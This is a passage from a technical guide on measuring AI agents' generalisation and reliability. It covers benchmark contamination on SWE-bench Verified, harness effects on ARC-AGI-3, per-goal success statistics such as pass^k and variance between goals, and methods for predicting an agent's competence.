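A random split can put near-duplicates of the training tasks in the held-out set. If an experimenter has 100 scenes for growing a lion that differ only in the order in which the text lists the objects, and holds out 20 at random, each will be practically identical to scenes the agent has practised. An agent that memorised those scenes will pass. Holding out whole groups, such as every scene with lions, avoids this problem. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 code repositories, so a random split would put tasks from the same repository in both the training and held-out sets. Holding out every task from three of the repositories would test the agent on unfamiliar code.

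Exposure in pretraining is harder to prevent. The experimenter chooses the goals used in reinforcement learning but often can't control what was in the underlying language model's pretraining data. If that data included a test task with its solution, the agent may succeed by recalling the solution. The success rate on held-out goals then rises and the generalisation gap shrinks, although the agent is no better at new tasks.

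The experimenter can also spoil a good test set by using it to make decisions. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the agent, and the experimenter may keep the one that does best on the held-out goals. Suppose there are 20 checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 60%, and the experimenter tests each once on 100 goals. The best of the 20 will score about 69% on average, by luck alone. Choosing prompts or harnesses this way also inflates the score. The standard remedy is to make such choices on a separate validation set and use the test set only once, at the end.

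Competitions face this problem on a much larger scale. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, received 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams in its two 2026 contests. With so many entries, some will do well on a visible leaderboard by chance, which is a good reason to rank teams on a private set of tasks, as ARC Prize does.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

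SWE-bench Verified shows how much exposure can matter for frontier agents. Each task gives the agent a bug report and a repository from before the bug was fixed. The agent must change the code to pass tests that the agent can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would no longer report scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

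OpenAI began its investigation after progress slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Its staff wanted to know whether the agents or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. They chose 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests checked for features that the description left out. The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that OpenAI selected for review, but the 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark. If no honest solution could pass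 them, an agent that had never seen the tasks could score at most about 84%.

OpenAI also found that some of the tasks were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, a Django task, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared around Django 4.1.

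To check other companies' models as well, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out details. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's ID to give the fix and the line numbers it changed.

Faulty tests lower the score by rejecting correct work, while exposure raises it. The two defects also interact, because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet hidden requirements that other models would meet only by chance. Success on tasks with such requirements may therefore be better evidence of memorization than of skill. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points exposure had added, so nobody can correct the old scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

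In the meantime, OpenAI recommended the public part of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Models questioned in the same way showed some exposure to it too, but less often, and none reproduced a complete fix word for word. For the longer term, OpenAI advised testing on tasks that experts write privately.

### Fresh tests for frontier agents

A developer can reduce the risk of exposure by building a test from events too recent to be in the model's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes such a test for hacking skills. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because those vulnerabilities might have been in the training data, OpenAI built another version from vulnerabilities of the preceding three months.

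Another approach is to invent tasks and keep them hidden. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced small turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. Some are public, while others are semi-private, meaning ARC Prize doesn't publish them but does run commercial models on them. Scores depend on how few actions the agent needs compared with people, so they are not plain success rates.

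Frontier models improved very quickly on the semi-private games. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). The record was 30.2% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and the leading models were close to 100% by November (ARC Prize, *Results*). The table combines these scores with scores on ARC Prize's standard harness, most of which come from Faisal.

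| Model | Month of 2026 | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness accounts for much of the difference between the columns. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that on the standard harness a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Switching to it raised GPT-6 Astra's best score on the same games by 37 points. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that similar settings had tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

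Measuring practised goals with one harness and held-out goals with another could therefore produce a large gap that has nothing to do with generalisation. A harness can also spoil a held-out test directly if its designers build in their knowledge of the games. For this reason, François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, bars harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

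The near-perfect scores are strong evidence that the best agents of late 2026 can succeed in games they have not practised. If an agent scores 99.9% on held-out games, its gap on games of that kind can't exceed 0.1 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra also seems to have learned the games as it played, since its notes in ARC Prize's replays contain rules and plans specific to each game. With the provider adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

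It is less clear how far these games are from the models' training. Developers have been able to study the public games since March, so the semi-private ones may now be more like new instances of a familiar type than new environments. Running commercial models on hidden tasks also carries some risk of leaking them, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges for an earlier set of puzzles. The games are also simpler than most real work, because the same action always has the same effect and each game has a fixed goal.

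Scores on the public games deserve more caution. On 29 July 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* recorded a score of 100% on the public games for Tycho, a system that builds and tests a program simulating each game. The best listed score on the semi-private games was then about 30%. These scores come from different systems, so the 70-point gap can't be attributed to exposure. Measuring the effect of exposure would require running one system, with one harness, on both sets of games and allowing for any difference in difficulty.

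Many smaller models still score very low on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles that involve no interaction, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. A high score on one kind of unfamiliar puzzle therefore doesn't guarantee success on another. These differences are not generalisation gaps as defined here, though, since nobody has shown that the models practised the earlier puzzles or that the two sets are equally hard.

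Smaller systems can do much better if they learn during the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on a compressed open-weight model that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 contest. The agents try short series of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files they can consult later. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, but the agents' success still depends partly on what they learn while playing. To measure only the competence an agent brings from training, an investigator should therefore start every episode with empty files and count what the agent learns within the episode as part of the skill under test.

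## Measuring the agent's success goal by goal

Suppose the investigator runs the agent 10 times on each of 20 held-out goals from one category. An agent that succeeds 6 times on every goal averages 60%, and so does one that always succeeds on 12 goals and never on the other 8. We can call the first agent erratic and the second, which has mastered only some of the goals, selective.

These agents need different remedies. The erratic agent can reach every goal, so its developer should look for why it fails in the other 40% of episodes. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared repeated runs of identical tasks and traced 60% of the divergence to the first two steps, which suggests starting the search there. Where a failed attempt does no harm, the developer can also let the agent retry.

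Retrying won't help the selective agent on its 8 failed goals. Training on them with GRPO won't help either, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt fails. The agent would first need easier versions of those goals, or demonstrations.

### Luck and real differences between goals

A success rate p measured over n episodes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the agent's competence. For 6 successes in 10, that is √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or about 15 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes.

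The formula gives zero when an agent succeeds in all ten episodes or in none. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that this result doesn't prove the agent's competence is exactly 1 or 0. An agent with a 74% chance of reaching a goal would succeed in all ten episodes about one time in twenty, and an agent with a 26% chance would fail all ten equally often.

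Because of luck, measured rates differ from goal to goal even when competence does not. To estimate how much competence really varies, the investigator takes the variance of the measured rates (their average squared distance from the mean) and subtracts the part that luck would produce:

variance between goals ≈ Var(p̂) − mean of p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

Here p̂ is the measured success rate on each goal. The subtracted term is the squared standard error, with n − 1 instead of n because dividing by n slightly underestimates the variation due to chance when there are few episodes.

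| | Erratic agent | Selective agent |
|---|---|---|
| Var(p̂) over the 20 goals | 0 | 0.253 |
| Mean of p̂(1 − p̂)/9 | 0.027 | 0 |
| Estimated variance between goals | −0.027, read as 0 | 0.253 |

The variance estimate for the erratic agent is negative, which a true variance can't be, because exactly 6 successes on each of 20 goals is more regular than chance would normally produce. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every goal would score between about 3 and 9 out of 10 on each, and the two terms would roughly cancel. For the selective agent, the square root of 0.253 is about 0.5, so its competence on a goal is typically 50 percentage points from its average.

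The variance between goals also determines how far the 60% applies beyond these 20 goals. In Milletarì and Kundu's model, the squared standard error of the average over M goals is the variance between goals divided by M, plus the average of p(1 − p) divided by the total number of episodes. The standard error is therefore 3.5 points for the erratic agent and 11 points for the selective one. If the selective agent had attempted each goal 100 times, its standard error would still be 11 points, because the uncertainty comes from testing only 20 goals.

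Treating all 200 episodes as independent would give both agents a standard error of 3.5 points. Milletarì and Kundu show the same mistake in a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, where pooling the attempts gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3.

### Goals with mixed results

A quicker check is to count the goals on which the agent both succeeded and failed. If its competence on a goal is q, the chance of seeing both outcomes in r attempts is 1 − q<sup>r</sup> − (1 − q)<sup>r</sup>. For q = 0.6, this is 48% with two attempts, 91% with five and 99% with ten. With ten attempts per goal, an erratic agent should therefore have mixed results on nearly every goal, and a perfectly selective agent should have them on none.

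The number of goals with mixed results, meaning both successes and failures, depends on the number of attempts as well as the agent. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* reports mixed results for 22% to 41% of agent–task pairs across several collections of records. The collection with the lowest share had about three attempts per pair, and the one with the highest had ten. These shares aren't directly comparable, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on a goal would have a 27% chance of mixed results in three attempts and a 65% chance in ten.

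Agents differ in how stable their scores are, even on identical tasks with equal numbers of attempts. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the share of tasks with unstable scores ranged from 18% to 46% depending on the model. Of 24 tasks that passed at least once in five runs, only 12 passed in all five.

Many agents consistently succeed or fail on some tasks and are erratic on others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested Agent S3, a system that operates a computer, with GPT-5 as its model. It completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% all ten times. It failed all ten attempts on about 22% of the tasks and had mixed results on the remaining 42% or so.

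### Dividing a fixed budget

An investigator who can run 200 episodes has to choose between testing more goals and repeating each goal more times. The table shows the trade-off for an invented category in which the agent averages a 60% success rate, with half of the variation due to luck and half to real differences between goals.

| Goals × episodes per goal | Standard error of the category average | Standard error on a goal with a 60% rate |
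|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 3.5 points | 49 points |
| 100 × 2 | 4.2 points | 35 points |
| 40 × 5 | 6.0 points | 22 points |
| 20 × 10 | 8.1 points | 15 points |

If only the average matters and new goals take no effort to make, one episode on each of 200 goals is best. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found a similar pattern on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the budget first on new questions and then on new prompt wordings.

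But one episode per goal can't distinguish an erratic agent from a selective one, and the formula for variance between goals would divide by zero. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) prove a related result: one run per task can give exactly the right average without showing that it is right. They recommend repeating a random subset of the tasks. On a coding benchmark, they ran each of 880 tasks once and 220 of them a second time. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave narrower confidence intervals than picking the same number of runs at random, with a median reduction of 31%.

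Finding partial mastery takes more repeats than that, and it makes sense to add them in stages. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a plan that starts with a few attempts at every task, then uses the rest of the budget where outcomes vary most. Because that plan is designed to estimate the average precisely, an investigator looking for partial mastery should also repeat some goals the agent never reached in the pilot, to check whether it can reach them. The investigator should calculate success rates for goals picked this way from the new episodes alone, since luck in the pilot influenced which goals were picked.

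### Succeeding every time

Some benchmarks now report consistency directly. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, a score for succeeding in all of k attempts. If an agent succeeds in c of n episodes on a goal, the estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes from n. This ratio is the share of all possible groups of k episodes that contain only successes. The benchmark averages the estimates over goals. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

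With k = 3, the erratic agent scores 20/120, or 17%, and the selective agent scores 60%. The calculation has to be done for each goal before averaging, because cubing the 60% average would give both agents 22%, which is far too low for the selective one.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) provides a real counterpart to this pair. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. A simulated user talks to the agent, and a program checks the resulting records. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

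| Model | Average success | Tasks completed 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra is much closer to the selective agent. Li and colleagues' standard errors imply a variance between tasks of about 0.21 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.12 for Kimi-K3. The maximum possible variance for an average near 58% is about 0.24. Qwen3.8-27B is closer to the erratic agent. It completed 89% of the tasks at least once, so its results were mixed on 78% of them.

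In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency with an index that doesn't reward a high success rate. It averages (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, so a task scores 1 if every attempt has the same outcome and 0 if exactly half succeed. The selective agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.04. The researchers ran 15 models, the latest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task on two benchmarks. Consistency was low throughout, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Using only five attempts somewhat inflates the index, since a task with a 50% chance of success would score 0.2 on average rather than 0. GPT-6 Astra's results on Thinkingbox suggest that at least one newer model is more consistent.

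A low score for succeeding every time doesn't show whether an agent always fails or succeeds inconsistently. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents solved none of the tasks labelled "divert" in all three attempts. But an agent with a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt would also score only about 3% on this measure. The share of tasks solved at least once helps distinguish the two cases. For GPT-6 Astra, the two scores were equal on tasks labelled "stop", so it solved each of those tasks either every time or never.

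### Succeeding on every variant

Repeated runs of one goal show only how consistently the agent achieves it, so the goal has to vary to show how much of a category the agent has mastered. AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps, does this by grouping its tasks into scenarios, each with three variants of a task. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) gives the example of a template for buying a shirt on Amazon, with blanks for the colour and size. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that the task score is the percentage of tasks solved, and the scenario score is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent solves all three variants. If every scenario included one blue shirt, an agent that can buy a shirt in any colour except blue could have a task score of 67% and a scenario score of zero.

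*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests. The test has 33 task types, each with ten variants that change the records and values involved but not the operation. These results are for agents that typed commands in a terminal.

| Model | Average success | Task types with all 10 variants solved |
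|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.3% | 9.1% |

If Claude Opus 4.6 had a 78.7% chance of solving each variant, it would solve all ten variants for only about 9% of task types. It actually did so for 40.6%, which shows that its successes were concentrated in certain types. It solved at least one variant in 96.9% of types, so in about 56% it solved some variants and failed others. Because it tried each variant once, these mixed results could reflect partial mastery or bad luck.

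When Bechard and colleagues ran the ServiceNow test three times with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of the average score was at most 1.4 points. If every task had a 78.5% chance of success, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Many tasks therefore probably had the same outcome each time, which favours partial mastery. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

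### Locating the boundary

When an agent reaches some goals in a category and not others, the investigator should first check that the failed goals are possible. AppWorld includes a program that solves each task, which shows that the task can be done. Without such a solution, failures caused by a faulty grader or a missing object can be mistaken for gaps in the agent's ability.

The next step is to compare the solved and unsolved goals to find how they differ. In Little-Zoo, carnivore goals could differ in the animals and seeds they require, in the other objects present, or in the order in which the text lists them. Elsewhere, the unsolved goals may be longer, use different wording, or lack something that the practised goals always contained, such as a list of valid actions. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task five ways and found that this reduced some models' performance much more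 than others', although most models handled tool errors well.

The ServiceNow results show such a boundary. Across the four models, the terminal agents solved all ten variants for 69% of the task types that involved ordering from a catalogue and 55% of those that involved creating a record. They solved all ten for none of the task types that required reading or computing a displayed value.

Some limits on an agent's competence come from its tools rather than its model. The terminal agents failed every task that involved impersonating another user, while agents with the same models succeeded on 95% of those tasks when they worked through a web browser. Giving the terminal agents a browser would fix that failure without further training.

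A pattern found by searching may be due to chance. Suppose 4 of the 20 goals involve a lion, and the selective agent fails all four. If its 8 failures fell on goals at random, the probability of this would be 1.4%. But if the investigator checks 20 unrelated features, each shared by four goals, the probability that at least one shows such a pattern is about 25%. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* reports a test result with a probability of 2.7%, which many researchers would accept as evidence, but the result was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

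The investigator can check a suspected pattern by writing it down and testing it on new goals. If the agent seems to fail goals that involve lions, for example, the investigator could write ten new goals with lions and ten with other carnivores, matched in length and wording, and run the agent five times on each. If the agent fails the lion goals again and reaches the others, the pattern is probably real.

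### Differences between training runs

Training can raise an agent's success rate on some tasks and lower it on others. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B on the 507 Thinkingbox tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Its average success rate rose by 9 points, but its measured rate fell on 126 tasks, while rising on 291 and staying the same on 90. The 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero on 164 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance alone. The share of tasks that the model completed at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed, so training had mostly made it more consistent on tasks it could already complete sometimes.

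Training the same model again on the same goals can also produce a different agent, because training involves random draws. Reducing the resulting uncertainty requires more training runs, not more episodes or goals. In Little-Zoo, MAGELLAN's carnivore error had a standard deviation of 16 points across eight runs, so its average has a standard error of about 6 points.

Averaging over training runs can also hide partial mastery. Suppose five agents from separate runs each master a different set of 12 of the 20 goals, and three agents master each goal. The average is then 60% on every goal, just as it would be if a single agent succeeded 60% of the time on each one. The investigator should calculate the variance between goals for each agent separately, then compare which goals each agent fails. A goal that every agent fails is probably hard, while a goal that only some agents fail may reflect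 chance differences between training runs.

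## Kinds of competence model and how they do on new tasks

Running 10 episodes per goal is impractical when there are thousands of goals. A competence model predicts the success rate instead. The model's input mainly determines whether it can do this for a goal the agent has never attempted. Some models use only the goal's record of successes and failures. Others use the text of the goal, the agent's internal activity as it reads that text, or other agents' results on similar tasks. A developer can also ask the agent how likely it is to succeed.

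### Running counts

The simplest method is to count successes and failures for each goal. The raw success rate is unreliable after only a few attempts, since one success in one attempt gives 100%. To correct for this, the MoPPS method from *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts every goal with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then adds the real ones.

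The counts define a Beta(α, β) distribution over possible success rates, where α is the number of successes and β is the number of failures, including the imaginary ones. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the estimated success rate. The starting distribution, Beta(1, 1), makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely and has a mean of 0.5.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 2 of its first 8 attempts at a goal. The distribution becomes Beta(3, 7), and the estimate is 0.3. The agent then improves through training and succeeds in 6 of the next 8 attempts. Adding these results gives Beta(9, 9) and an estimate of 0.5, well below the latest success rate of 0.75, because half of the evidence comes from a weaker version of the agent.

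MoPPS corrects for this by discounting old evidence by a factor λ between 0 and 1. After s successes in k new attempts, the update is:

α′ = λα + (1 − λ)α₀ + s

β′ = λβ + (1 − λ)β₀ + (k − s)

Here α₀ and β₀ are the starting values, both 1. With λ = 0.5, the second round in the example gives α′ = 1.5 + 0.5 + 6 = 8 and β′ = 3.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 6, so the estimate is 8/14, or 0.57. With a smaller λ, the estimate would follow the agent more closely but would rest on fewer attempts and be noisier.

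Discounting works only for goals that the agent keeps attempting, because MoPPS updates a goal's counts only when that goal is in the current training batch. If the agent last tried a goal 1,000 updates ago, the estimate still describes the agent as it was then. This is staleness, the part of a competence model's error that comes from using data from an earlier version of the agent.

Qu and colleagues tested MoPPS, which chooses practice questions with estimated success rates near 50%, on mathematics, number puzzles and geometry. The models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and they were not agents in the sense used here because each question needed only one answer. The rank correlation between estimated and measured success rates (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) rose during training and settled above 0.5.

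That was accurate enough to save a lot of computation. On mathematics, the smallest model averaged 51.8% accuracy after 737,000 practice attempts. With a rival method that tested candidate questions before choosing among them, it averaged 52.0% but needed 2.9 million attempts.

MoPPS has only the starting values for a held-out goal, so it predicts 0.5 whether the agent would always succeed or always fail. The per-goal records in Little-Zoo defaulted to zero, which was just as uninformative. Qu and colleagues also tried setting the starting values by testing every question on the untrained model. Doing this for held-out goals would require running episodes on them, which a competence model is supposed to avoid.

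### Probes that read the model's activations

As a language model reads a question, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a prediction. The probe can do this before the model writes anything, so a prediction takes little more compute than reading the question.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict a model's success on mathematics and programming questions from its activations. Each model answered every question 50 times, or 5 times for the largest model, to provide the outcomes for training. The table compares the probes' average AUROC on three sets of mathematics questions with that of a simple predictor that uses only the words in the question. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly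 chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Questions solved | Probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80.9% | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The Qwen models gave one answer per question, while GPT-OSS-20B's result was the most common of five answers. The probe became less accurate for GPT-OSS-20B as reasoning effort increased. One likely reason is that the probe uses only what the model has computed before it starts reasoning, and at higher effort more of the outcome depends on the reasoning that follows. However, a non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was present in a form that a linear probe couldn't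 use.

On programming questions, the probe scored 0.91 for a small Qwen coding model, but the words alone gave 0.86. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe scored between 0.67 and 0.71.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also compared human difficulty with model difficulty on about 4,000 competition problems, using difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes trained to predict the human ratings achieved rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for probes trained to predict a model's own success rate. The success-rate probes were least accurate for GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort. Human and model difficulty also diverged as that model reasoned more, and the correlation between the human ratings and the probe's predictions fell from about 0.65 to 0.45.

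Even so, the probe's predictions of model difficulty identified which problems the model would fail better than the human ratings did. An investigator therefore shouldn't use human difficulty ratings as a substitute for measuring the agent's competence. Goals that people find hard may be easy for the agent, and vice versa.

These probes can make predictions for questions the model has never attempted, but the tests mostly used new questions from familiar sets, and they involved single answers. In a multi-step task, success can depend on something the agent discovers only later, such as an error message on its tenth action, which activations recorded at the start can't contain.

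### Item-response models

Exam designers have long used item response theory to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions from the same set of results. Applied to agents, its simplest form gives each agent i an ability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task j a difficulty β<sub>j</sub>:

P(agent i succeeds at task j) = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − β<sub>j</sub>), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

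If ability equals difficulty, the predicted success rate is 50%. The rate rises to 73% if ability is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. The abilities and difficulties come from a table of results with a row for each agent and a column for each task.

A task that no agent has attempted has no results from which to estimate its difficulty, so Ge and colleagues predict the difficulty from the task's description. They first fit abilities and difficulties to the known results, then fit a linear regression that predicts difficulty from features of the task. The features include an embedding of the task and its solution, and ratings by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 of qualities such as how complex the required fix is. They then put the predicted difficulty and the agent's known ability into the formula above.

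The table gives the AUROC on held-out tasks from four coding benchmarks. The simplest predictor uses an agent's average success rate as its prediction for every task. The upper bound comes from a model fitted to all the results, including the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Agent's average only | With task features | With features, whole benchmark held out | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | – | 0.945 |
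| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.674 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.719 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | – | 0.932 |

The score of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified relies partly on the reference solution and the hidden tests. In a separate comparison that used only the language models' ratings, the score was 0.786 with the problem statement alone, 0.797 after adding the state of the repository, 0.833 after also adding the tests, and 0.845 after also adding the solution. A developer deciding whether to give an agent a new bug has no solution yet and often no tests, so a score of about 0.80 is more realistic.

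Predictions of difficulty are much weaker for new kinds of task. Krsteski and Meyer predicted difficulty for 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks, including web navigation and cybersecurity. When other tasks from the same benchmark were in the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty was 0.40. For a benchmark absent from the training data, it was 0.23, compared with 0.10 for a predictor that used only the length of the task description.

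Large prediction errors can still be useful for checking a held-out set. Krsteski and Meyer suggest that a task much harder than predicted may be impossible or have a faulty grader, while one much easier than predicted may be familiar to the models from their training data.

The method also needs an ability estimate for every agent. Ge and colleagues handle new combinations of model and harness by adding the model's ability to the harness's ability. For combinations missing from the training data, this gave an AUROC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.852 for a predictor that used only each task's average success rate.

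Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified to test whether the model's ability and the harness's ability add together. They don't add exactly. One company's harness gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but gave GPT-4o one of its worst, 26%. The departure from addition was usually small, though. Among the runs where models and harnesses overlapped enough to separate their effects, the model accounted for about 81% of the variation in ability, the harness for 14%, and the particular pairing for 5%.

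Bulut's predictions of the overall success rate for 36 new pairings of model and harness were off by 7.4 points on average. The simpler method of averaging the same model's results in other harnesses was just as accurate, with an error of 7.2 points.

Neither approach can estimate the ability of an entirely new model. The direct solution is to run the model on a few well-chosen tasks. In Bulut's tests, abilities estimated from 25 tasks correlated at 0.98 with those estimated from the full benchmark.

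*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) predicts a new model's success rate without having it attempt the tasks. The method computes how probable the model makes the actions in 500 recorded episodes of ALFWorld, the household simulation, and compares the pattern with those of models whose success rates are known. Across 100 open-weight models, the predicted success rates on ALFWorld correlated at 0.88 with the measured ones, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size. On a set of web tasks, model size was the better predictor. The method can make predictions for new agents but not for individual new goals, because it returns a single success rate for the whole set of tasks.

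An item-response model with only one ability per agent also makes the same predictions for any two agents of equal ability, even if each has mastered a different half of the tasks. It cannot represent the effect of practice either. If the agent's ability is estimated from its practised goals, and other agents find the held-out goals no harder or easier than the practised ones, the whole generalisation gap becomes prediction error, as with the expert groups in Little-Zoo. The investigator can avoid this by estimating a second ability from a few held-out goals.

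### Asking the agent before it starts

An agent's own estimate of its chance of success requires no training data and is available for any goal someone can describe. Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for this estimate on each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that they couldn't work out a solution before predicting. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

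Experience of failure helped some models. In the contract experiment described earlier, each model received nine offers in a row and could see how its previous contracts had turned out. All the models remained overconfident, but the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts and earned more as a result.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) later extended the test to multi-step tasks. It asked three open-weight models for estimates before they worked in a computer terminal, and ran each model 32 times per task. The table gives the results for an easier benchmark, TBLite, and a harder one, Terminal-Bench 2.1.

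| Model | Success, easier | Overestimate, easier | Success, harder | Overestimate, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

The models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, but by slightly less than their success rates fell. These are averages, and errors on single tasks can be much larger. On one task that involved authenticating a connection, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success and failed all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 also predicted 88%, and it succeeded 26 times.

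Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work, so comparing the two shows how that training affected the estimates. On the easier benchmark, the success rate rose by 13 points, while the average estimate fell only from about 80% to 77%. The overestimate shrank by 16 points, but most of this apparent gain in self-knowledge came from the agent succeeding more often.

### Estimates during and after a task

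Once the agent has started work, an estimate can use what has happened so far. The estimate is then about that one episode, not the agent's competence on the goal, and good early progress may just be luck.

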